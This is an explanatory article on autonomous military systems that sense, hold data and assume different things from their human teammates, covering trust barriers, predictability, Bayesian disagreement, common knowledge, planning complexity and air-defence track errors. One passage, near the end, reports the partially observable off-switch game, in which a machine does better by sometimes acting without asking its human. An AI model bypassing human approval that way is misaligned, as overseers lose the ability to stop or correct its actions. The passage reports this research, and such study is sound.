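# Autonomous military systems that sense and assume different things from their human teammates, and why joint behaviour becomes hard to predict

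## What it means for a machine and its human teammates to work from different information

An autonomous military system is a machine that chooses among courses of action, within set limits, without a person directing each step. Drones that pick their own route and ground vehicles that carry supplies behind a patrol fit this description to some degree. An automated system, such as many air-defence weapons, follows fixed rules. There is no clear technical line between the two, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). People and machines that depend on one another's work during a mission form a human-machine team. Each member needs some idea of what the others will do next, which is harder to predict when they work from different information.

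A short official statement of the problem comes from the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The Board is a committee of independent advisers to the US secretary of defense. An autonomous system may have other sensors and data sources than its human teammates, the Board wrote, and so it "may be operating on different contextual assumptions of the operational environment". The Board attached no accident, measurement or experiment to that sentence, so it stands as expert judgement. It belongs to the first of six barriers to trust, which the Board thought could undercut even a well-engineered machine once it joins a team:

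1. The machine does not sense or reason the way a person does.
2. The machine registers too little about its own condition (a low battery, a task beyond its design limits) or its surroundings (ice on a wing, a false satellite signal).
3. Teammates cannot easily observe the machine, predict it, redirect it or audit it afterwards.
4. People and machine lack common goals, or lack knowledge of the goals they have in common.
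5. The interface is too slow or clumsy for the moment.
6. The machine learns, so its abilities drift away from the ones its testers checked.

The problems the Board listed separately compound one another. Different sensors and data make a machine harder to predict, and a poor interface keeps people from discovering the difference. Learning on the job widens it. The Board warned that this can cause "teammate surprise", when a machine's behaviour drifts from what its operators expect, and suggested joint rehearsals, a record of the machine's training and less static testing. The categories also overlap. The Board illustrated conflicting goals with airliner accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the glide slope (the descent path to the runway) while the flight computer was executing a go-around (the climb away from an abandoned landing). That conflict could also be described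 as a difference in assumptions about whether the plane was still landing.

The barrier about sensing and reasoning covers two separate differences between people and machines: how they process information and what information they receive. Because they process information differently, a person and an image classifier may disagree about the same photograph. The Board said the machine's "reasoning" can take a strikingly different path, and the ICRC similarly complained that image recognition in 2019 made mistakes no human would make. Differences in the information they receive arise before any processing, and would cause trouble even if the machine reasoned exactly like a person.

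### Three ways the information can differ

A machine and its human teammate sense different things when they detect different physical signals, or the same signals from different places or times. For example, a supply vehicle and a soldier might be moving along a path at night. The vehicle's thermal camera detects the heat of a man lying behind a hedge forty metres ahead, and the vehicle stops. The soldier's eyes need reflected light, and there is almost none. Because the soldier can't see the man, the vehicle appears to have stopped for the hedge.

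A machine and its human teammate differ in data when they rely on different stored or transmitted information, such as maps, target files, training data or messages. Suppose the vehicle plans its route from a month-old map that shows a bridge still standing, but the soldier heard at this morning's briefing that shelling had destroyed it. The vehicle's sensors all work perfectly, but it turns towards the river because its map is out of date.

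Soldiers can inspect a map, but they can't read through the training data, the examples from which a learned system acquired its behaviour. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the most common data problems in autonomous systems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and a mismatch between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift. According to *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), it means that a system will not always perform in the field as it did in testing, and that some of its failures are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) also lists the quality, availability and bias of data among the causes of unpredictable outcomes.

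A contextual assumption is something that one side takes as given about the surroundings, such as who is likely to be present or whether a position signal can be trusted. For example, a soldier and an autonomous vehicle may have identical satellite receivers showing the same coordinates. If the soldier knows that the enemy jams satellite navigation in the area and may be feeding receivers false positions, but the vehicle's software treats the coordinates as true, the two will head for different places. Better sensors or a fresher map would not help, because the difference lies in what each assumes about the signal.

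Teammates can exchange sensor readings and messages by radio, but a machine's assumptions usually go unstated in its design, and nobody thinks to send them. An enemy can exploit these unstated assumptions. In *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) discuss the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force plans to fly alongside crewed ones. They quote a Chinese military maxim for electronic warfare, "hide the real and inject the false", and ask how anyone could train a machine to suspect its inputs, or even its training. Built-in validity tests are one answer, but they point out that once those tests are standard, the enemy can try to fool them.

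### Why armed forces want the difference anyway

Armed forces buy machines largely to detect things people cannot, process information people cannot process in time, or work in conditions people cannot survive. A thermal camera, for example, is useful because it detects what a soldier cannot see. The Defense Science Board listed the conditions in which autonomy is useful: rapid decisions, large or very mixed volumes of data, intermittent communications, complicated coordination, danger, and long endurance. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a US expert committee of the National Academies, gives a civilian example. Rescuers worked with search dogs and drones after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, and the committee saw no reason to require a dog or a drone to search by the same cues as a person.

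Heavy data and broken communications, two of the Board's conditions, are reasons to want an autonomous machine, but they also prevent its teammates from following what information it is using. Even a good link does not solve this. Hayhurst and colleagues report that pilots in current demonstrations exchange data with prototype wingmen through handheld tablets. A 14-inch screen can show only so much, and large amounts of extra data can leave the pilot overloaded and less alert. Giving everyone all the information is therefore impractical, so designers have to work out which differences in information matter for the machine's next action.

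Experts disagree about whether a machine that senses and works so differently should count as a "teammate" at all. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, quoted by the National Academies committee, doubts that designers can build machines that live up to the word and asks whether "users will be misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers supertools, tele-bots or active appliances, terms that make clear the human is in charge. Quentin Ladetto raises a similar concern in the preface to *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre. He writes that a team ordinarily means people with a shared goal and some solidarity, and that perhaps "interaction" or "use" would be a better word for a machine. The National Academies committee concedes that current AI falls well short of a good teammate but keeps the term because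 armed forces have long worked with animals, interdependence is what makes a team, and calling a machine a teammate does not make it a person's equal in authority or responsibility. On predictability, the committee has the stronger argument, since a soldier whose safety depends on a vehicle's next move needs to foresee that move whatever the vehicle is called. Shneiderman's worry still applies to people's tendency to assume that a teammate standing next to them has noticed roughly what they have noticed.

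### Predictable to whom

Holland Michel (2020), in the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, defines two terms for what people commonly demand of military AI. Predictability means that the system does what people expect, and understandability means that it does so for reasons people can follow. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, cite that study and tie predictability to the question "what will the system do?" Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer that question, and they include incorrect outcomes as well as correct ones.

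The press release for the 2020 study, UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, describes "significant ambiguity" over what "predictability" and "understandability" mean. Spazian and colleagues stress that neither quality is fixed or can be measured universally, because how well operators can anticipate a system depends on their own capacity to understand it and on the environment around it.

Whether a machine is predictable therefore depends on who is predicting it. Its predictability to a teammate is how well that teammate can predict what it will do next, using only what they know. An engineer watching the supply vehicle's camera feed might predict every halt, while the soldier walking beside it on the same night might predict none.

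Reliability is how consistently a machine works as intended. It differs from predictability because, as Doyle and colleagues note, failure can be predictable. A vehicle that breaks down whenever it rains is unreliable, but a patrol can plan around it. A drone that gets home 99 times in 100 by routes nobody can foresee is highly reliable, but dangerous to share airspace with. Reliability also depends on the user. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues for assessing whether a system is reliable for a given task in a particular user's hands, rather than whether it is reliable in general.

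The ICRC distinguishes narrow predictability, which is knowing the process by which a machine works, from broad predictability, which is knowing what will come of using it. Its example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine may go off every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes it reliable and predictable in the narrow sense, but nobody knows who will step on it or when. The same is true of an anti-radar loitering weapon, which circles until it detects a particular radar signal and then dives at the source. Its user does not know which radar it will hit, where, or whether civilians will be nearby.

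A machine that follows fixed rules, as a landmine does, can still be unpredictable to people who lack the information it acts on. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example always halts when its camera registers a warm body within fifty metres. The soldier knows this rule but cannot detect warm bodies in the dark, and so cannot tell when the next halt will come. If the vehicle has halted on one stretch of path in ten, the soldier can do little better than forecast a one-in-ten chance of a halt on the next stretch, as if the halts were random. Giving the soldier a screen that shows the camera's picture would make the halts predictable without any change to the vehicle's software.

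A screen that shows a machine's inputs helps its human teammates less when the machine's workings are hard to understand. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which proposes that people act as handlers of opaque AI systems, holds that such systems are necessarily somewhat unpredictable, since no user can be fully confident how they will behave in a particular deployment. A teammate may therefore lack the machine's inputs, an understanding of how it processes them, or both, and supplying one does not supply the other.

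People most readily confuse predictability with explainability. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood describes a growing body of research on explainable AI, which tries to make artificial systems understandable to the people they affect. Much of the explanation that armed forces ask for comes after the event. The Defense Science Board, for example, wanted every machine to keep a comprehensible and unalterable record of the reasoning behind its actions. The soldier could use such a record to learn the next morning why the vehicle braked, but it would not have helped the driver behind avoid running into it. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons policy, would object that explainability and predictability are linked, and that users lose predictability when they don't understand a system well enough. That seems partly right, since explanations of past halts surely teach people what to expect,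 but the soldier in the example understands the vehicle completely and still cannot predict when it will stop.

### Tracks, data links and the human veto

Much of the accident record comes from air defence, which has its own terms for who holds what information. A track is a system's running record of a detected object's position, motion and presumed identity. The identity is presumed because radar measures only where an object is and how it moves, so a person or software has to infer what it is. One source for that inference is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query and reply that marks an aircraft or vehicle as friendly. A correct reply is good evidence that the object is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, since a friend's equipment may be broken. Units then exchange tracks, positions and orders over a data link, a radio network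 such as Link 16. Data links are meant to reduce differences in the data units hold, but they transmit wrong identities as readily as correct ones. Misidentification can lead forces to fire on their own side, as when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024.

Armed forces also classify machines by how closely people supervise them. A human in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it, while a human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can veto its actions. Lawfare, a national-security law publication, gives examples with different degrees of independence. A person picks the target of a homing munition before launch, and the weapon only follows it. A missile-defence system identifies and selects incoming targets itself, usually with an operator able to intervene. A loitering munition can search for, choose and attack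 a target without further human involvement. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey that found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and another 50 recognised targets but left the decision to a person. In 2019, people supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time.

The ICRC says a human veto is useful only if the supervisor has a current picture of the situation, enough time, and a working link or switch. It adds that even all three are not always enough, because operators tend to trust the machine too much and some air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before anyone could stop them. The supervisor's job is harder when the machine has different information. If it starts to do something unexpected, either it has gone wrong or its sensors have picked up something the supervisor doesn't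 know about. The supervisor should use the veto only in the first case, but the two can look identical, and an air-defence crew may have seconds to decide.

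## What theory says about predicting a teammate who sees something else

Two observers can both reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same truck. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In the odds form of the rule, an observer starts with some odds that the truck is hostile and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be from a hostile truck than from a friendly one.

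### One truck, two estimates

Suppose an armed autonomous vehicle and a soldier are guarding a road at dusk when a truck approaches. The vehicle has no information about local traffic, so it starts from a 50% chance that the truck is hostile, or odds of 1 to 1. Its thermal camera then detects a heat pattern that hostile trucks produce 8 times as often as other trucks. This raises the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

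The soldier heard at a briefing that a friendly convoy was due, and so starts with a 5% probability that the truck is hostile, or odds of 1 to 19. Through the dust, the soldier sees no markings on the truck, which is twice as likely if it is hostile. This raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. The machine fires because its own estimate has reached the 80% threshold its designers set, although the soldier is about 90% sure the truck is friendly.

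Neither side has made a mistake in arithmetic. Combining each starting point with each piece of evidence gives four possible estimates that the truck is hostile:

| | Machine's thermal reading (8 times likelier if hostile) | Soldier's view (2 times likelier if hostile) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's starting point (50%) | 89% | 67% |
| Soldier's starting point (5%) | 30% | 10% |

Only the combination of the machine's own starting point and its own thermal reading exceeds 80%. The same thermal reading would have left the machine at 30% if it had been given the soldier's briefing. If it had kept its starting point but had the soldier's view of the truck, it would have reached 67%. No part of the machine was broken, and either change would have prevented the shot.

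The machine's odds are 76 times the soldier's. A factor of 19 comes from their different starting odds and a factor of only 4 from their different evidence, so more sensor data need not help. Suppose the two exchange readings over a data link, but not the briefing. If the readings err independently, each side can multiply its starting odds by 16. The soldier's estimate rises to 46% and the machine's to 94%, which strengthens the machine's case for firing. If they had also shared the briefing, both estimates would have been 46% and the machine would have held its fire.

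### Two sources of surprise

A soldier who knew the machine's reading, starting point and threshold could predict that it would fire, even while thinking the shot a terrible mistake. Without any of this information, a soldier can only guess and will sometimes be surprised.

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event to which someone gave a probability q carries a surprise of −log₂ q, so an event expected half the time carries 1 bit and one expected 1% of the time carries 6.6. Averaged over many occasions, a person's surprise at a machine splits into two parts:

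Expected surprise = H(A|O) + KL

Here A is the machine's action and O is what the person observes. The conditional entropy, H(A|O), is the uncertainty about the action that would remain even for a perfect forecaster who had only the person's information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the extra surprise that arises when the person's mental model of the machine gives the wrong probabilities.

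Suppose a soldier sees an unmarked truck in the dust at dusk, and the machine fires on 20% of the occasions that would look like this to the soldier. A soldier who knows that rate gets 2.32 bits of surprise when the machine fires and 0.32 when it doesn't, an average of 0.72. Nobody with only the soldier's information can achieve a lower average. A soldier who expects the machine to fire just 1% of the time gets 6.64 bits when it fires and almost none when it doesn't, an average of 1.34. The wrong mental model therefore adds an average of 0.62 bits of surprise.

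Sharing data reduces the first part and training reduces the second. No amount of training can bring the soldier's average below 0.72 bits while the thermal reading stays hidden. Data without training may not help either. Suppose a screen shows the soldier the thermal reading, and this reading fully determines whether the machine fires. The first part drops to zero, but a soldier who can't interpret the reading and keeps expecting a shot 1% of the time still averages 1.34 bits, all of it from the wrong mental model. Transparency displays, which show what a machine perceives and why it is acting, are meant to reduce both parts.

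A machine can also announce what it is about to do. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026), which designs messages for machines in a search-and-rescue task, shows how short such an announcement can be. An agent needs 18 bits to name the cell it is heading for, 218 to send its position and its raw scores for 25 cells, and about 1,480 to send a status report in English. The 18-bit message is the most useful of the three for a soldier who only needs to keep out of the way, but it would not help the soldier judge whether the machine was right.

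### Coordinating over a link that can fail

Announcements and shared data both depend on messages arriving. The coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows a limit on what messages can achieve when they might not arrive.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, but won't move without knowing that the message arrived. General B sends back an acknowledgement, but won't move without knowing that it arrived. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

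*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains that when messages can be lost, no number of them is enough to guarantee a joint attack, even if every one arrives. If some exchange did guarantee it, there would be a shortest such exchange. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, the receiver would have to attack even if that message never came. The last message would therefore be unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would work, which is a contradiction. Only an exchange with no messages avoids this contradiction, but then B would never have heard of the plan.

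The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can fail arbitrarily, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it. Even if the generals don't have to attack simultaneously, no plan can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

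Whether a fact is common knowledge can change what people are able to work out. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Two muddy children can each see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has realised that the other would have said yes the first time on seeing a clean forehead. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out. Similarly, if someone briefed the soldier about the convoy in one room and loaded the same schedule into the machine in another, both would have the information, but the soldier still couldn't count on the machine having it.

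An enemy who jams the radio creates the conditions of the theorem. The team can't create new common knowledge by radio during the jamming, but it keeps what it already had. Halpern and Moses note two sources of common knowledge that don't depend on messages: information that every member has from the outset, and a shared clock. If everyone can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. A team that agreed beforehand to turn back at five unless it heard otherwise can therefore try to coordinate without communicating, and rules for lost communications follow the same logic. The agreement is safe only if no countermanding order has to cross the jammed link, since an order that reached one member and missed another would split the team.

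Halpern and Moses themselves raise the objection that real teams don't need certainty. They say that if messages fail in a suitably random way, it is easy to design a plan under which the second general very probably joins the first. For example, if each message independently has an even chance of arriving, General A can send ten copies and attack without waiting for an answer, because the chance that General B receives none of them is less than one in a thousand.

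Sending ten copies works well against static and bad weather, but less well against jamming, which can block all ten at once. Models of lost links often make the same optimistic assumption that failures are random. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026), for instance, treats them as dropouts with a set probability. Relying on repeated messages also requires someone to act first without confirmation. A patrol leader might accept that risk when a supply vehicle is changing route, but not when a machine is about to fire across the patrol's path.

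Delay causes a milder version of the same problem. If every message arrives but may take up to two seconds, the team still never reaches full common knowledge. It can reach a weaker kind, in which everyone learns the fact within the same two seconds. That is enough for most purposes, but members may act on different information for up to two seconds. Halpern and Moses compare this to the "window of vulnerability" in a database whose sites have not all recorded the same transaction.

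### Planning in advance for separate observers

Designers could in principle avoid messages altogether by working out beforehand what each team member should do after anything it might observe, but this requires a great deal of computation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first published as a conference paper in 2000, that planning becomes fundamentally harder once two or more agents have separate observations, even when they share a single goal.

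Exact planning methods for one agent with an incomplete view of its surroundings take exponential time in the worst case. When two agents have different incomplete views, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical method. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

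A planner for one agent can summarise everything observed so far as one set of probabilities about the world, and choose the next action from that. Two agents with different observations have no such shared summary. What the first should do after seeing smoke depends on what the second would do after each thing it might have seen, and vice versa. A planner for both therefore has to decide together how each agent will respond to everything it might observe.

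The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents is given the position of one square in an enormous grid and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other agent was given. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must match. The agents can be sure of success only if they have worked out a consistent tiling of the entire grid in advance, and deciding whether one exists is extremely hard.

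The number of joint choices grows quickly even in tiny problems. If two agents each have three possible actions and make one of two possible observations at every step, they have 9 joint choices at the first step. At the second they have 81, because each agent needs a response to each possible observation. They have 6,561 at the third step and 43 million at the fourth.

According to *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026), an unreliable link leaves the problem in the same class of difficulty. Their model lets the chance of communicating depend on where the agents are and what they do, which represents jamming better than random dropouts would. The paper applies it to a simulated medical evacuation in which aircraft and boats carry patients to hospital. Over seven steps, the best possible plan scored 6.62 with full communication, 6.36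 (96% as much) with intermittent communication and 3.27 with none.

That result is encouraging, but the benefit varies with the task. Over six steps of the same evacuation, the three scores were almost identical. In a firefighting problem, intermittent communication brought no benefit. In a standard puzzle about listening for a tiger behind a door, it brought well under half the benefit of full communication. Planning the eight-step evacuation also exhausted the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Exact plans for a real mission are therefore a long way off, so designers use shortcuts. The agents in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, for example, weigh only the immediate value of a message against the resources needed to send it.

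All these plans assume one planner writes the instructions for every member of the team. Nobody can install a policy in a soldier, so a machine has to estimate what the soldier knows and will do. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, argues that most current AI is badly suited to this because it rests on models of a single decision-maker. Such models treat everything other people do as chance, a mistake known as the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A machine designed this way would treat a soldier's dash for cover as noise, even though it is good evidence of something the machine hasn't detected.

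### Common ground

People coordinate all the time without common knowledge in the strict sense. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) try to explain how by extending Herbert Clark's work on conversation to teams in general. In their account, team members must be able to predict one another, have enough common ground, and be able to redirect one another.

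Common ground is the knowledge and expectations that team members share and know that they share. It allows a relay runner to shout "stick" and have the next runner reach back for the baton. Klein and colleagues describe it as a process in which people keep testing, updating and repairing their understanding of one another, and stress that it does not mean everyone having the same data. In their account, the standard of understanding required depends on the stakes. A nod is enough in friendly chat, but two people negotiating a contract will check each point. This resembles the good-enough reply to the coordinated attack problem, except that people raise or lower the standard as they go.

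Common ground has three parts: what the members bring to the activity, what has happened in it so far, and where things stand now. The soldier's briefing belongs to the first part. A human sentry on the same road would probably have been at the briefing too, or would mention not having been. The soldier can easily assume the same of the machine. Klein and colleagues say expecting others to see events as we do is reasonable in many settings, but imagining the other's point of view is more powerful. A machine with a thermal camera and no briefing starts with different information from the soldier's, so the soldier would be wrong to expect it to interpret events the same way.

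Shared routines also let people draw conclusions from what a teammate doesn't do. If a patrol's drill is to halt on seeing a tripwire, a scout who keeps walking in effect reports that none is in sight. Suppose an autonomous vehicle replaces the scout and its sensors can't detect a thin wire. The soldiers behind it may draw the same conclusion when it keeps moving. The vehicle moves just as they expect, but what they infer from its movement puts them in danger.

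Klein and colleagues also describe a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to support the joint work, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They borrow an example in which Bob, who doesn't know the way home from a party, follows Alice's car. If they agreed to this directly, Alice drives more slowly and avoids complicated shortcuts. If a third person arranged it and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed, he may think she is lost when she takes side streets, and stop following her. An autonomous vehicle can likewise keep to routes that its followers can foresee, even when a faster one is available. But it can't always give notice before dropping out, because the failure that separates it from the team may also cut its radio.

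Klein and colleagues built this theory from cases, drawing on relay races, highway driving and football coaching, and did not measure how much common ground a team needs for a given level of performance. Timothy Koschmann raises a deeper objection, that Clark's model doesn't adequately explain how meaning emerges from one step of an interaction to the next. This weakens the theory as an account of conversation, but it matters less for the practical advice, which only requires teammates to find out where their assumptions differ and correct them.

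### Observability, predictability and directability

Klein, Woods and colleagues applied these ideas to machines in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues later turned them into three design requirements in their work on coactive design. Observability means teammates can see the relevant parts of a machine's status and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means its actions are regular enough for others to rely on when planning their own. Directability means the machine and its teammates can influence each other's actions.

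The requirements now appear in official guidance. *Quenching thirst for human machine teaming guidance*, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, defines observability more narrowly, as transparency into what an automated partner is doing relative to the progress of the task. It adds that the information must be good enough for the operator to intervene effectively.

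The first two requirements correspond roughly to the two parts of surprise. Observability supplies missing information, and predictable behaviour makes it easier to build a correct mental model. Directability doesn't reduce surprise but limits the damage, because a soldier who can stop the machine can safely be wrong about it more often. It also depends on the other two, since a stop button is of little use to a soldier who doesn't anticipate the shot.

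Making a machine predictable to its teammates can also make it predictable to the enemy. If it always takes the same route, for example, an enemy can wait in ambush. Designers can avoid this by making the machine predictable only to people who have information the enemy lacks, such as a route list agreed that morning. This again relies on common ground that the team established before it set off.

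### When a machine has reason not to ask

Directability assumes that the machine will let people direct it. The off-switch game is a simple model of that choice, in which a machine can act, shut down, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. In the original version, a machine with the same goals as the person never has a reason to bypass them if they are rational and fully informed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side private information and found that even a machine with the same goals can then do better by sometimes acting without asking. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the machine knows which version the deletion code was written for. The best average payoff is 1 if the machine always asks, but 1.75 if it runs the old code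 without asking and asks only about the new code, which can crash an old system. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can even make it best for the machine to ask less often. The model assumes a single round, a rational person and no penalty for asking, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### What the models leave out

The Bayes example allowed two possibilities, a hostile truck and a friendly one, but real observers may not consider the same possibilities. If the soldier is wondering whether the truck belongs to a farmer and the machine has no category for civilians, exchanging probabilities will not make them agree. Even when they consider the same possibilities and have the same data, people and machines can interpret a report differently. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared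 awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that shared awareness therefore requires more than shared information. They also conclude that intelligent machines cannot share awareness with people at all, partly because the machines cannot reason about what might have been. They base this stronger conclusion on conceptual argument, without an experiment.

Measuring surprise in bits also ignores consequences. An unexpected halt and an unexpected shot score the same if the soldier gave each a 1% chance. A designer who minimised average surprise might therefore produce a machine whose routine movements were easy to predict but whose rare dangerous actions were not. The formula also leaves out time. A soldier who could work out the machine's next move in a minute may have only two seconds under fire. Finally, the formula treats the machine's behaviour as fixed, but a machine that learns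 on the job can change enough to make even an accurate mental model outdated.

The example's largest omission is that it simply assumed the heat pattern was 8 times more likely from a hostile truck. Suppose the true ratio were 2 on a hot evening, when the sun had warmed all the metal in the area. Starting from 50%, the correct estimate would be 67%, and the machine should hold its fire. But if its software still used the 8 that its designers had measured in cooler weather, it would compute 89% and shoot.

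## Measurements of machine sensing and data on test ranges and in the field

Unlike the soldier and the machine in the truck example, air-defence crews cannot assume that they are all looking at the same object. Their displays combine reports from many radars, and US analysts have spent decades comparing what different crews' displays showed for the same airspace. Most of the systems they studied are automated rather than autonomous, but an autonomous aircraft or missile battery that joins such a network will work from the same tracks.

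### How one aircraft becomes two tracks

*Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) describes how software turns a radar's anonymous detections into tracks. The software groups detections that seem to come from one object, estimates the object's position and velocity, and predicts where the next detection should appear. The prediction determines which detection joins the group next, so one wrong grouping makes another more likely.

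Combining several radars is harder, because small faults make them report the same aircraft in different places. A radar slightly misaligned with true north places every aircraft to one side of its real position. The sideways error is the angle in radians multiplied by the distance, so one milliradian (about a seventeenth of a degree) gives an error of 100 metres at a range of 100 kilometres. A few hundred metres is enough to cause trouble. Even 5 milliradians gives only 2 kilometres at a range of 400 kilometres, so the geometry doesn't support the claim in *The Single Integrated Air Picture* (Masinsin, 2000) that a few milliradians produce errors of tens of kilometres at long range.

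Units also kept their tracks in different coordinate grids and synchronised them to different time standards, according to Masinsin. Here are calculated sizes for some typical faults, for an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second:

| Fault | Error in reported position |
|---|---|
| Radar misaligned by 3 milliradians, aircraft 200 km away | 600 m |
| Clocks 1 second apart | 250 m |
| Report 2 seconds old, aircraft turning at 1 g | 20 m |
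| Report 14 seconds old, aircraft turning at 1 g | about 950 m |

The last two rows assume that software extends the old track in a straight line. Errors can also add up. If the aircraft is crossing the radar's line of sight, the first two faults together can put one ship's report 850 metres from an accurate one.

Software then has to decide whether two reports 850 metres apart come from one aircraft. If it merges only reports within 500 metres of each other, it will display one aircraft as two, which engineers call a dual track. Raising the limit to 1,000 metres prevents this error, but the software will then display two fighters flying 800 metres apart as one. No limit avoids both errors, and the only real solution is better alignment.

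A loose rule also allows track swaps, in which two tracks exchange their streams of detections. Suppose a crew has correctly labelled one aircraft friendly and another hostile, and the two then fly close together. After a swap, the hostile label follows the friendly aircraft, so a missile fired at the "hostile" track will go to the wrong aircraft, and nobody will fire at the real attacker. Bath considers dual tracks less serious, though a crew may waste a second salvo on an aircraft that isn't there. Operators who know from another source that only one aircraft is present also lose confidence in the display.

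Slow networks increase the uncertainty in shared position data. Suppose a radar measures an aircraft's position every 2 seconds but the network can send an update only every 12. Another unit may then have to extrapolate the position for up to 14 seconds. Bath calculates that this makes the uncertainty about three times as large if the original measurements were accurate to 1,200 feet, and five times as large if they were accurate to 30 feet. Delay therefore increases uncertainty by a larger factor when the sensor is more precise.

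By the same calculations, uncertainty rises sharply once a network loses more than 1% of its messages. Real links could be far worse. Masinsin reports that the cruiser USS Horne, using the older data link Link 11, had 80% connectivity with other units at best and less than 15% at worst, depending on the radio frequency. Connectivity isn't quite the same as the share of messages that arrive, but even 80% is so far below 99% that the difference doesn't matter much.

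Weather and terrain also cause differences in what sensors detect. A layer of air can trap radar waves and leave a blind zone above it, so one ship's radar can miss a cruise missile that a radar elsewhere detects. Turbulence can produce echoes that drift at about 60 knots and resemble a small aircraft. When an aircraft goes undetected for long enough, the software deletes its track and the identity the crew had given it. The crew then has to identify the aircraft again when it reappears, perhaps seconds before it releases a weapon.

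A network can also count one report twice. Suppose a destroyer detects an aircraft, and a radar plane relays the report without marking where it came from. A missile battery that receives both copies may treat them as independent. If each report has a typical error of 100 metres, averaging two independent ones would reduce the error to 71 metres. The battery's software therefore records 71 metres when the real error is still 100. It then rejects detections it should have accepted, which creates new dual tracks.

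Double counting distorts estimates of an aircraft's identity as well as its position. Evidence that is 8 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a non-hostile one should raise a 5% probability of hostility to 30%. If the software counts that evidence twice, the probability rises to 77%, and if it counts it three times, to 96%. A battery that would probably have held its fire at 30% will then probably shoot.

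### What exercises found

The US programme to give every unit the same picture of the sky needed a way to measure how far the pictures differed. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines several measures, including these:

- Completeness = objects with at least one track ÷ objects present
- Ambiguity = tracks that match a real object ÷ objects tracked
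- Spurious share = tracks that match no object ÷ all tracks

Suppose ten aircraft are in the air, and a ship's system tracks eight of them, shows one of those eight twice, and shows one track that matches no aircraft. Completeness is 80%, ambiguity is 1.125 tracks per tracked aircraft, and 10% of the tracks are spurious. A commander who only counted the tracks would miss these errors, because the display shows ten tracks for ten aircraft.

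Another measure, commonality, is high when every unit has the same track number, position and identity for each object. Two units that make the same mistake can therefore score perfectly, so the task force separately measures whether the identities are correct. All these measures use the tracks that a unit's computer can display. They don't measure whether anyone looked at the display or understood it.

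Paul Symborski is an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In CNA's *Navy Interoperability*, he describes reconstructing what each crew's display showed during an exercise and comparing it with satellite-navigation positions recorded aboard the aircraft. He also goes to sea and stands beside the commander to hear how people talk about what the displays show, because recordings can't capture what people think they are seeing. In a typical problem, the displays in a destroyer, a radar plane and a fighter show different positions, courses or identities for the same jet, and none of the people using them knows. CNA calls such cases "incredibly common", but gives no rate.

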